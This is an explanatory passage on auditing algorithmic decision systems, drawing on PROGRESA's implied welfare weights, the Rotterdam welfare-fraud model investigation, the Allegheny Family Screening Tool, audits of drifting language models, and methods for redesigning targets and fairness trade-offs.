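Björkegren and colleagues applied this method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos (about $20) a month. The government introduced it in 320 randomly chosen villages before another 186, so the researchers could compare similar households with and without the money. The programme raised consumption by about 16% and reduced young children's sick days, but it had little average effect on school attendance.

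They then analysed how the programme's 1999 poverty score ranked 7,767 households. Both columns below are logarithms, so zero is neutral and a negative number means lower priority or a lower weight.

| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 0.606 | −0.174 |
| Higher income (per log unit) | −0.237 | −0.190 |
| Each additional household member | 0.116 | 0.104 |
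| Head completed middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 |

The ranking strongly favoured indigenous households, but these households also gained much more from the money. Once the researchers accounted for this, the apparent ethnic favouritism disappeared, and the implied weight on an indigenous household was about 0.84 times the weight on a similar non-indigenous one. The preference for less educated households remained, with the ranking implicitly counting a gain to a household whose head had finished middle school about half as much as the same gain to another household.

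Policy documents emphasised children's health and education, yet effects on these contributed less than 1% of the programme's implied value. Consumption contributed about 45%, and the rest came from simply providing the transfer. Parents' choices influence health, education and consumption, so the method measures only how far the government's valuation of these outcomes differed from the parents'. A weight near zero on schooling would mean that the government and parents agreed on its value, not that the government was indifferent to children.

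The same estimates can show what a different goal would have produced. A programme designed only to improve schooling would have favoured richer and smaller households, and children would have missed 0.146 days of school a month instead of 0.169. A programme designed only to raise consumption would have given indigenous households even higher priority than PROGRESA did.

Björkegren and colleagues also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023. The median respondent gave indigenous households a slightly positive weight of 0.065. The government's poverty score, as revised in 2003, implied almost the same weight (0.062), but it still put much less weight on educated households than the residents did.

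### What the method assumes

The researchers must choose which outcomes to include and assume that any others were unaffected or did not matter to the government. They must also choose which characteristics could have influenced the welfare weights. If a government secretly favoured one region and the analysis omitted region, the preference might appear as a weight on income. The calculation also assumes that each household cost the same to include and that any effect on other households was the same whichever household was helped.

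The full method needs at least one characteristic that affects how much people benefit but not how much the government values them. Without one, the researchers could not tell whether a household ranked highly because it gained more or because the government favoured it. For PROGRESA, they used household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If the government had deliberately favoured households with young women, the estimates could be wrong.

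The negative weight on indigenous households is less certain than it appears in the table. It becomes positive in some versions of the analysis, including one that values each extra peso of consumption equally and one that uses only data on who was eligible. In most versions it is still well below the weight inferred from the ranking alone, so there is stronger evidence that larger benefits explain much of these households' priority than that the programme disfavoured them.

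Inferred weights also may not match anyone's intentions. An official in 1999 might have been mistaken about who would benefit, and several people may have compromised on a rule that none of them would have chosen alone. According to *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026), by the same researchers, civil society groups could do such a "value audit" without a government's permission. They would still need good estimates of the programme's effects. For the invented city's fraud checks, that would mean measuring how a check affects different families, which benefits offices rarely do.

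### The Rotterdam investigation

Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021. Each year, the city investigated the people with the highest scores, on average 1,000 of them. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model and tested it directly, which outsiders can rarely do.

Lighthouse Reports (2023) spent nearly two years getting access to a model. It made more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam handed over its model. The city first released the source code, a list of variables, its own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. After months of negotiation it also released the trained model file.

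The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent charts summarising each variable. The journalists found that the web page containing the charts also contained the underlying records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was an accident and asked them to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the journalists decided to keep it for the analysis and delete it after publication.

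The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) notes that a full public account of the model came six years after its introduction. That account emerged by accident, so auditors elsewhere cannot count on getting one like it.

The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The journalists first compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and non-parents. This showed which groups scored highly but not why, because parents also differ from non-parents in age, housing and past relationships.

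They then made two copies of the data, making everyone a parent of one child in the first and a non-parent in the second. They left all other facts unchanged and scored both copies. In the real data, parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7. When only parenthood changed, the factor fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other facts associated with being a parent.

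The table shows the results of similar tests, some of which changed several facts at once.

| People compared | How much more likely the first group was to be flagged |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch speakers and proficient ones | 2.2 times |
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

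The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule. If the evaluation meant that the model's flags were right 50% more often than random selection would be, about 32% of the people it flagged had broken a rule.

The documents also showed that the model's label did not match the city's stated aim. Rotterdam told the journalists that it wanted to discover changes in people's circumstances quickly, so that nobody received too much or too little for too long, but its model predicted whether an investigation would find a breach of the rules. A household that had reported everything correctly but received too little would presumably count as "no fraud". Writing the aim and the label side by side would have exposed this problem before anyone trained a model.

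### What the journalists could not know

Rotterdam did not release the labels, so the investigation could not establish whether women with high scores had broken the rules more or less often than men with the same scores. The journalists also did not know which people in the data the city had chosen at random, so even if the labels had shown a difference between groups, it could have reflected whom investigators had looked at most.

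The training data did not resemble the city's welfare population. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. Age was nevertheless the model's most important input, and younger people received higher scores. The journalists repeated their tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results, but they could not test the model on the people it had scored in practice.

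Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had suspended the model after its own assessments found bias that it could not remove. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED attribute the suspension to external auditors' findings that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data might produce biased results. Anyone can now change a recipient's details and see the effect on their score at *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a website that runs the model.

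### Audits with little access

Most people who challenge a system get much less information than the journalists did. When a hiring tool disadvantages a group, American employment law lets the employer defend it by showing that it serves a business need. The person suing must then show that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same need. This could mean building a rival to a large commercial model without access to its training data.

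*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a less compute-intensive way to show that such an alternative exists. The claimant trains as few as seven small models and measures the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates. A formula then predicts the best trade-off for a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's tool has much less equal selection rates than the predicted best at the same accuracy, a better model should exist.

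The employer would still have to provide a small sample of training data and estimates of the model's size and the total amount of training data. Both sides would also need test data. Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on artificial data, so its reliability in a real dispute is unknown.

The method measures accuracy against the label the employer chose, so an auditor cannot use it to show that the employer should have chosen a different one.

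### When an audit expires

Even a thorough audit describes a system only as it was when it was audited. Organisations increasingly use language models owned by another company, which can change or withdraw them. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long audits of such models remain accurate.

Facchini asked models to decide whether to invest in a startup and how much, changing only the founder's name and university. Each run covered 216 founder profiles, with 25 repetitions of each. Facchini began with four models in September 2025 and repeated the task in September and October 2026, collecting 248,400 decisions in total from five providers' models.

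All 16 runs favoured founders from elite universities. Within a year, providers had retired two of the four original models, and a third was no longer available through the service used in the first audit. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but its preference for elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The prompts were identical, so their wording could not explain the change, and the study could not identify the cause.

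In 2026, an auditor could therefore still have warned an investment fund about the preference, but should not have relied on the 2025 estimate of its size. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, while the providers in the study gave zero to six months' notice of changes. Facchini recommends recording the exact model version with every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes.

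The evidence comes from one kind of decision, and Facchini developed most of the theory after seeing the first two rounds of results. However, the problem also occurs outside language models. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and about 30% of the variables changed between the 2017–18 and 2020–21 versions.

A written comparison of targets may stay valid longer than the measurements, because retraining a model on new records changes its scores but not its label, which stays the same until someone replaces it. With a language model, the user describes the goal in a prompt, so there may be no label for the task. An auditor of such a system should therefore keep a copy of the prompt and check whether anyone has rewritten it.

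### What an audit cannot decide

Suppose a hospital says its software finds the sickest patients, but an audit shows that it finds the most expensive ones. The hospital could fix the mismatch by changing the label that the software is trained to predict. It could also announce that its aim had always been to save money. The ideal and actual targets would then agree, but the sick patients the hospital turned away would be no better off.

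Inferring weights from decisions has the same limitation. The PROGRESA analysis can show that the ranking gave less weight to educated households, but neither the analysis nor the survey of residents can show whether it should have. Comparing the inferred weights with the survey results might still help a government that had not realised what its formula implied.

An audit can also repeat an omission in the system it examines. If the invented city's auditors measured only money, they would not check whether the system gave any weight to claimants' fear of home visits. Interviews with claimants could add that fear to the list of outcomes, but the city would still have to decide how much fear it was willing to cause to recover an overpayment.

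## Critical methods from human-computer interaction research

An auditor who compares a system's label with its aim still assumes that people should be scored. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people design and use computers, have developed or borrowed methods for questioning this assumption too. They watch staff at work, hold workshops with the people affected, trace the history of official categories and sometimes write fiction. They have applied several of these methods to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child neglect and abuse in Pennsylvania.

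### What the Allegheny tool predicts

Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. When someone reports a family, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the home. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse, but screeners have discretion over the rest, most of which allege neglect. Since August 2016, screeners have seen a risk score from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest) before deciding.

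The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that the model estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. Investigators never see the resulting score. If a household's highest score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives there, the software recommends an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override the recommendation. If every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it recommends no investigation.

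The tool predicts whether officials will remove a child from home, but their decisions don't always reflect whether the child is safe. A neglected child who never comes to the county's attention again looks the same in the training data as a child who was safe. If a judge removes a child from an adequate home, a high score for that child counts as correct. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that target because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

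The county still uses the tool in 2026. Its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, now describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", while an older version described it as the likelihood of future placement outside the home. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom built the tool, still describe the prediction as removal from the home in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

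The developers can reply that removal is a reasonable proxy if it tracks harm. A 2020 study of the tool in *JAMA Pediatrics* found that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. Stronger evidence comes from Larimer County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool by the same developers. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial there that randomly varied whether staff could see the score. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when staff could see it. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the score seemed to free screeners to concentrate on other details of the allegation. A tool with an imperfect label may therefore still make children safer. Allegheny County's 2024 review listed measuring the effect on child safety as future work.

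### Five errors of abstraction

Engineers simplify a problem by treating part of the world as a set of inputs and outputs and leaving out the rest. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five errors, called traps, that designers make when they simplify this way. A researcher using the list compares what the model includes with what happens around it.

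| Error | What the designer overlooks | Example from child welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Parts of the system outside the model | Allegheny's developers reported accuracy for each child, but screeners see one result for the whole household |
| Portability | Differences between one setting and another | Black children were 4% of those involved with the agency in Larimer County, while over half of Allegheny's reports involve a Black child |
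| Formalism | Aspects of fairness that no formula captures | Equal error rates would not let a parent correct the records behind a score |
| Ripple effect | Changes in behaviour that the technology causes | Some Allegheny screeners reran the tool with altered details to work out how it scored families |
| Solutionism | The possibility that technology is not the best answer | A family reported for poor housing may need rent money more than a score |

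Selbst and colleagues recommend working through the errors in reverse, starting by asking whether a technical solution is appropriate. The list is useful for finding omissions but does not rank them. It also gives no rule for how much of the world to include, so two researchers could apply it carefully to the same tool and reach different conclusions.

### Studying the institution

In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up", meaning to study powerful people and institutions as closely as they had studied the poor. American courts score defendants on the risk that they will miss their trial or reoffend. In *Studying Up*, Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) applied Nader's idea by building a model that instead scored judges on the risk that they would unlawfully jail someone by setting unaffordable bail. Court records can support either model, so scoring only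 defendants is a choice about whose conduct to monitor.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed call screeners in Allegheny and observed them at work for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The county's review summarises many of their findings. Screeners did not know which facts the tool used or how much each counted, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also felt that managers discounted their feedback. They decided whether to trust a score by using the details of the allegation to build an account of what was happening in the family.

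Kawakami and colleagues also found that screeners knew the tool's prediction differed from what they were trying to decide. According to conversations reported by Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners look mainly at the child's age and the allegation to judge whether the child is likely to be safe. A screener who overrides a high score may therefore be judging correctly, but about something other than what the tool predicts. In a table of agreement between workers and the tool, this would look like a mistake by one or the other.

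The software fault that gave some families wrong scores in the tool's first year provided a natural test of how closely screeners followed the tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the ones displayed. This is good evidence that screeners were not simply obeying the tool, although most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. An earlier study by Chouldechova and colleagues found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the investigations the tool made mandatory.

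Staff elsewhere seem to give the scores even less weight. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers ignored middling scores and discussed very high or low ones, but seldom changed a decision to match them. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on history and knew too little about the family's circumstances, but the researchers found no principled resistance to the tool. In Allegheny, by contrast, decisions moved closer to the scores after 2016. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the tool's effect there to the default of investigating high-scoring cases, which may help explain the difference.

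This method depends on access, which the institution controls. Call screeners are also not very high in the hierarchy. They did not choose removal as the label, and studying the officials and developers who did would be closer to what Nader meant by "studying up".

### Two comparisons by race

Studies of the tool's effect on Black families seem to contradict each other, mainly because they compare it with different things. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 reports made between January 2010 and September 2019.

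| Study | Who decides | Gap in investigation rates between Black and White children |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The tool alone (hypothetical) | 20 percentage points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Screeners with the tool | 9 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Screeners before the tool | 10.9 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Screeners with the tool | 7.6 points |

The studies cover different periods and count cases differently, so only the comparisons within each study are reliable. Those comparisons are compatible. The tool alone would have produced a larger gap than screeners using it did, and screeners produced a smaller gap with the tool than without it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) finds it ironic that screeners reduce the bias of a tool meant to reduce theirs. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the comparison with the tool alone is "purely theoretical",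 since the county never meant it to work without people. That comparison is still relevant to any proposal to extend the default recommendations.

The before-and-after study also found that the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The overall gap in investigations dropped sharply in the year the tool arrived and later rebounded, but the reduction lasted among reports with the highest scores.

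The gap probably narrowed partly because more White families were investigated. The share of reports that screeners closed but that ended in a removal within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. The researchers say this is consistent with the tool disproportionately adding high-risk White families to the investigation pool. That is an improvement if those children were in danger, but a smaller gap alone could not establish this, because more investigations of safe White families would also narrow it. The researchers therefore also examined unnecessary investigations, which fell overall for both groups. Among the highest-scoring reports, however, investigations that led to no removal became more common.

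Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) summarises a commissioned study by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince of Stanford University. They compared about 31,000 children before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 afterwards, in a period that included the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The county sees "striking alignment" among the studies because the Stanford figures also show racial gaps narrowing, by 32% for investigations, 92% for cases opened and 100% for removals. The county's summary marks only the figure for cases opened as statistically significant. The overall investigation rate rose by two percentage points, although one of the county's aims was to avoid needless investigations. The rise was concentrated among high-scoring reports, while low-scoring families faced fewer investigations.

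Most of the evidence from Allegheny uses the agency's own actions as the measure of success. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, defined an accurate decision to investigate as one that led to further action. Rittenhouse and colleagues use foster care placement as a proxy for severe maltreatment. They acknowledge that some removals are mistaken or biased, but argue that the tool probably did not change how often this happens. Their comparison over time can still be valid despite such errors, but it cannot show a harm that the agency has always inflicted.

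### Design choices as policy

The American Civil Liberties Union's 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, examined a different part of the system. The ACLU obtained the model's weights and records of reports from 2010 to 2014, then looked for technical choices that worked like policies. The developers had called one threshold for choosing features "rather arbitrary".

One such choice was to show only the household's highest score. In the audit's hypothetical example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the youngest child, but the 15-year-old's score puts the whole family in the high-risk group. Under this policy, 33% of Black households would have been high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. When each child kept their own score, Black and non-Black children received most scores at similar rates. Developers who tested accuracy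 child by child could have missed the difference between households. The county already assessed every child in a household before it had the tool, but the tool could have displayed each child's score separately.

The auditors also retrained the model without data on whether anyone in the household had ever been on juvenile probation, which a family can never change. These records flagged 27% of Black households and 9% of others. Removing them lowered the AUC, the measure of how well the model ranks children, only from 0.739 to 0.737, and cut the share of affected families labelled high-risk by more than 10%. Mental health records from public services could add up to three points to a score, but families who paid for private treatment would probably have no such record.

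The ACLU's method combines interpretation with retraining, so it can show that an alternative was available. The audit is limited because the auditors mostly studied a version that the county had since replaced, and because they measured accuracy against removal, a label they criticise. They asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received none by publication.

### Asking the people affected

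Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, is a method for considering human values while a system is still being designed. The researcher lists the people the system will affect, including those who never use it, and the values at stake for them. The researcher then questions or observes those people and studies how particular features would support or undermine those values. In one project, Friedman's team put screens in windowless offices showing live video of a public plaza. The office workers liked the view, but the team also surveyed people walking through the plaza, whose privacy the video affected.

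The method can reveal a conflict that the paying customer has no reason to mention, but it does not provide a way to resolve it. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009) also warned that a ready-made list of values may lead researchers to find what they expected.

Allegheny County did some of this work by holding community meetings and commissioning an ethical review before the launch. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the county's Department of Human Services agreed with the reviewers that declining to use the most accurate measure of risk would itself raise serious ethical problems. That argument is persuasive if screeners must estimate risk anyway, but it does not show that removal is the right risk to predict or that an investigation is the right response to a high score.

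In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues asked whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. They held seven workshops with 35 people, including parents, lawyers, social workers and managers of charities. Participants feared that the tools would widen surveillance and make agencies more punitive. They wanted affected families to have more say, and some said the money for the tools would do more good if it went to families. Participants also suggested alternatives with little or no technology.

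The county replied in its review that the concerns "did not appear justified". It noted that the researchers had not shown participants the evidence of smaller racial gaps, and that some comments were about child welfare in general. The first point is fair, because that evidence might have changed participants' minds about bias. But it has no bearing on whether the money should go to families. Complaints about the whole system are also relevant, since the tool helps decide who enters it.

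*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites earlier research in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such systems. People's views may depend on whether a high score leads to an offer of help or an investigation.

### Where the categories come from

Historical research can find problems before a system has scored anyone. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) compared the inputs of Rotterdam's welfare fraud model with the history of Dutch welfare policy. They first used existing histories to identify the kinds of people officials had treated as undeserving, then looked for the same distinctions in the city's published list of 315 inputs.

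Dutch welfare was long designed around families with a male breadwinner, and officials judged mothers by their moral conduct. In the 1970s, publicly funded research on Surinamese and Antillean families linked Black kinship and single motherhood to reliance on welfare. From the 1980s, policy increasingly held people without work responsible for their situation. Van Schie and colleagues argue that the model continued this history by using a woman's age at first childbirth, number of children and past relationships to estimate the risk of fraud.

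They list 14 inputs that fit the pattern. In 2021 the city removed seven of them, which covered sex, language and health. It kept age and six facts about family life, including age at first childbirth. A reviewer looking for protected characteristics would notice a field for sex, but might need the history to see why a mother's age at first birth deserves the same scrutiny. They also note that almost none of the 315 inputs had a direct causal link to fraud, and that the list left out how much benefit a person received and for how long.

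This reading has weaknesses. A critic who chooses 14 inputs out of 315 can find support for many interpretations. Some of the 14 barely mattered, such as the number of past unmarried partners, which had an importance of 0.45 on a scale where age had 100. Importance also does not show whether a fact raised or lowered the score. Critics can therefore use history to identify which inputs to test, but measuring their effect still requires a test like the one journalists ran on the Rotterdam model. Van Schie and colleagues present their method as a complement to such audits, which are hard to do before a system is in use.

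### Building and imagining something else

Philip Agre, an artificial intelligence researcher, proposed critical technical practice, a way for engineers to criticise their own field. The engineer identifies an idea the field takes for granted, looks for what that idea leads the field to neglect, and builds something centred on the neglected part. In the 1980s, many researchers assumed that intelligent action meant making a plan and carrying it out. Agre observed that people improvise most of their daily routines. He and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by responding to its immediate surroundings without a plan.

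An engineer applying the method to Allegheny would first identify the assumption that risk lies in the family. This assumption leaves out the risk that the agency poses to a family, for instance by investigating parents who have done nothing wrong. The engineer could use the same records to predict how likely each investigation is to find nothing, and show that prediction to supervisors. Barabas and colleagues made a similar reversal when they modeled judges.

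Building an alternative forces critics to deal with practical difficulties, and a working program is harder to dismiss than an essay. But the new tool may rely on the old data. A model of unnecessary investigations, for example, would still depend on what investigators chose to record. Other engineers may also adopt the technique and ignore the criticism.

Satire and design fiction need no access to data. In design fiction, a researcher describes an imaginary product in convincing detail so that people can argue about the world it would exist in. A satirist can faithfully apply an accepted method to an indefensible goal, as *A Mulching Proposal* did with audits. Its fictional researchers raise the main objections to their own work and then dismiss them, so the satire also targets complacency.

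A satire of the Allegheny tool might describe a county that wants its scores to predict removals perfectly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 children score 20, and courts currently remove 20 of those 50, along with a few lower-scoring children. The county persuades the courts to remove all 50 and nobody else. The score now predicts removal perfectly, but the courts have taken another 30 children from their homes, and some of the children they no longer remove may be in danger. The story makes clear that predicting removals is different from keeping children safe, but it is not evidence that any court behaves this way. Satire is also less effective when people disagree about the goal, and many people think the state should sometimes remove children.

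### Objections to these methods

Thirty-five workshop participants cannot represent every family in contact with child welfare, and people who volunteer may have unusually strong views. Qualitative researchers reply that they are looking for kinds of harm and the reasons for them. A few screeners are enough to reveal that staff are guessing how a tool works, and the county can then investigate this in a survey. But a small sample cannot show that most families oppose the tool. Even small studies were once rare. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) found only one study in its collection that had consulted child welfare workers.

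Critics who want to abolish Allegheny County's predictive model need to explain how screeners should decide which child welfare reports to investigate without it. The county makes more than 80 of these decisions a day, and the main alternative to a model is often a form that staff fill in by hand. In a Californian comparison cited by the county, a predictive model and a manual tool each picked out the 7% of children it rated riskiest. Of the children the model chose, 33.0% later had a substantiated allegation of abuse, compared with 12.8% of those chosen with the manual tool.

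Some critics do offer alternatives. The ACLU retrained the model without probation records, and workshop participants proposed spending the money on families. Critics can also be right about a fault without knowing how to fix it. The objection is strongest against someone who compares the tool with an ideal system and ignores how badly people made these decisions before. The county estimated that screeners used to close 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigate 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The estimate depends on how the county measured risk, but inconsistent screening was a real problem.

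An organisation can invite criticism and then proceed as planned, as Amsterdam did after its council of welfare recipients objected to scoring. Sherry Arnstein, writing about American city planning in 1969, classed consultation as a form of tokenism when nothing guarantees that people's views will count. Allegheny County's record is mixed. It opened its data to outside researchers and says it has adjusted its screening policies partly in response to staff. But when it reviewed the critical research in 2024, it mostly planned to improve training, feedback and the presentation of scores, and did not propose to reconsider whether to predict removal.

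Defenders of participation reply that this is a reason to give participants more power and involve them sooner. Families could help choose the target before anyone trains a model, and the agency could publish its reasons for rejecting their advice. The agency would still make the final decision unless the families had a veto.

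## Changing the target, the weights or the constraints

An agency that accepts that its goal is wrong but still wants to use prediction can change what the system optimises. It can train the model on a different target. In one case, predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected for extra care. The agency can also predict several outcomes and combine them with stated weights, or set limits that the system may not cross whatever the gain. Or it can keep the same target and change how much each past record counts in training.

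### Several outcomes and one total

One formula covers most of these redesigns. Let Dᵢ be 1 if the agency acts on person i and 0 if it does not, and let yᵢₖ be the predicted size of outcome k if it acts. The agency chooses whom to act on so as to maximise

Σᵢ Dᵢ × (Σₖ wₖyᵢₖ), subject to Σᵢ Dᵢ ≤ n and any other limits

The weight wₖ is the value of one unit of outcome k, with harms given negative weights, and n is the number of people the agency can reach. A new target changes the list of outcomes. Reweighting the training records changes the predictions that go into the formula but not the formula itself.

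Suppose the invented city has time to check one more person, and the candidates are Ada, Ben and Cem. The table gives the expected results of checking each one, in units worth €100.

| | Ada | Ben | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment stopped | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Underpayment corrected | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Harm to the claimant | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Total, counting only overpayments | **10** | 6 | 1 |
| Total, after subtracting harm | 4 | **5** | −1 |
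| Total, after also adding underpayments | 4 | 6 | **7** |

The city checks a different person under each total, although the predictions stay the same. Its officials do not have to agree on exact weights. If harm counts in full, Cem ranks ahead of Ben whenever they value a euro of corrected underpayment at more than about 86 cents of stopped overpayment.

A limit on expected harm could stop the city from checking Ada, whatever weights it used. If the city banned checks with an expected harm above 5 units, it could not check her even if she might owe €100,000.

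### The best available trade-offs

Officials may find it easier to choose weights once they know what they would give up with each choice. Suppose the city's engineers build four models, starting with the one that found 60 overpayments in 100 checks and wrongly flagged single parents more often than other claimants.

| Model | Overpayments found in 100 checks | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
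| P | 60 | 5 points |
| Q | 55 | 2 points |
| R | 50 | 3 points |
| S | 45 | 0 points |

The city can discard R, because Q finds more overpayments and has a smaller gap. P, Q and S form the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on another. To choose among them, the city has to decide how many more missed overpayments it would accept in return for a smaller gap.

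Comparing four models does not show whether a fifth would be better. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) derives the frontier of best possible trade-offs between the two across every possible rule for a yes-or-no decision, including rules that use group membership. The best rules all start from p, the probability of the outcome given everything known about a person, and apply separate cut-offs to each group. The frontier depends on how p is distributed in each group, what the decision-maker gains and how designers measure fairness. It does not depend on whether engineers correct for unfairness before, during or after training. Someone who claims that an employer could have used a less discriminatory tool could therefore compare the employer's tool with the frontier, given good estimates of p for each group.

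A measure of fairness can include how a decision affects people. Suppose a check does 2 units of harm to an overpaid claimant and 5 to a correctly paid one. With the city's original list, the average harm is 0.51 units per single parent and 0.26 per other claimant, even though the flags are equally reliable for both groups.

A rule on the frontier may still be unfair. Wilms and Heitz show that under some fairness measures, the best rule passes over people with high probabilities and selects people with lower ones. For example, if a city must make its flags equally reliable for two groups, it can skip the most suspicious claims in the group with the more reliable flags and check less suspicious ones instead. This makes the flags equally reliable by investigating more people who did nothing wrong.

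The frontier also depends on what the label measures. If p is the probability that a caseworker investigated someone, the best rule is only the best way to balance fairness against agreement with caseworkers' past decisions.

### When a cost in accuracy is not a cost

Engineers often warn that making a model fairer will make it less accurate. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, the law professor Ignacio Cofone (2025) collects examples of this warning from Google, an American defence research agency and several academic fields. He replies that accuracy only means how well a model's predictions match the recorded variable. If that variable is biased, predictions can match it less often and still be right more often about what matters.

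Suppose a firm has 100 applicants, 50 men and 50 women, and 20 of each would do the job well. Its managers picked 25 men, including all 20 who would do well, but only 10 women, all of whom would do well. An engineer trains a model on these choices, then requires it to select 20 men and 20 women. The model has to select five fewer men and ten more women than the managers did.

| Model | Agrees with the managers | Right about who would do well |
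|---|---|---|
| Copies the managers | 100% | 85% |
| Equal numbers, with the right people dropped and added | 85% | 100% |
| Equal numbers, with people dropped and added at random | 85% | 77% (on average) |

The second row supports Cofone's argument, since an apparent loss of 15 points is a gain of 15. The third row shows the argument's main limit. Requiring equal numbers does not identify which ten women the managers overlooked, and a poor choice makes the firm's decisions worse than before. Agreement with the managers is 85% in both cases, so the firm cannot distinguish the two cases without evidence of how well people do the job.

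Cofone argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but accepts that one may exist in particular cases. A trade-off is more likely when the label is good, as with a blood test for diabetes. Cofone also argues that some definitions of fairness, such as equal error rates, already include accuracy and so cannot conflict with it. This argument is less convincing, because a designer can equalise error rates by making the model less accurate for the group it used to serve well.

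### Predicting the decision people deserved

A more ambitious approach is to estimate what fair decisions would have been and train a model to predict them. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) calls the fair decision the "desert decision", meaning the one a person deserved for their actions, efforts or abilities. Nobody has recorded these decisions, so the paper infers them from the pattern of actual ones.

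Take a bank that favours one group of loan applicants. Among applicants with the same finances, let τ be the share who deserve a loan. The method makes three assumptions:

1. What applicants deserve does not depend on their group once the model accounts for their finances.
2. The bank's unfairness runs in one direction. It refuses a share d of deserving applicants from the disadvantaged group and approves a share f of undeserving applicants from the advantaged group, but never the reverse.
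3. At least one recorded fact, such as a missed payment, affects what people deserve but not how unfairly the bank treats them.

The bank then approves τ(1 − d) of the disadvantaged group and τ + (1 − τ)f of the advantaged group. Two equations are too few to solve for the three unknowns, τ, d and f. Under the third assumption, a statistician can write the equations separately for people with and without a missed payment. That gives four equations and four unknowns, because τ differs between the two sets of people while d and f stay the same.

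| Invented approval rates | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 30% | 15% |
| Advantaged group | 68% | 44% |

Only one solution fits these figures. It implies that 60% of applicants with no missed payments deserved a loan, compared with 30% of those with at least one. The bank refused half of the deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group and approved a fifth of the undeserving ones in the advantaged group. A fair model would apply the 60% and 30% rates to everyone.

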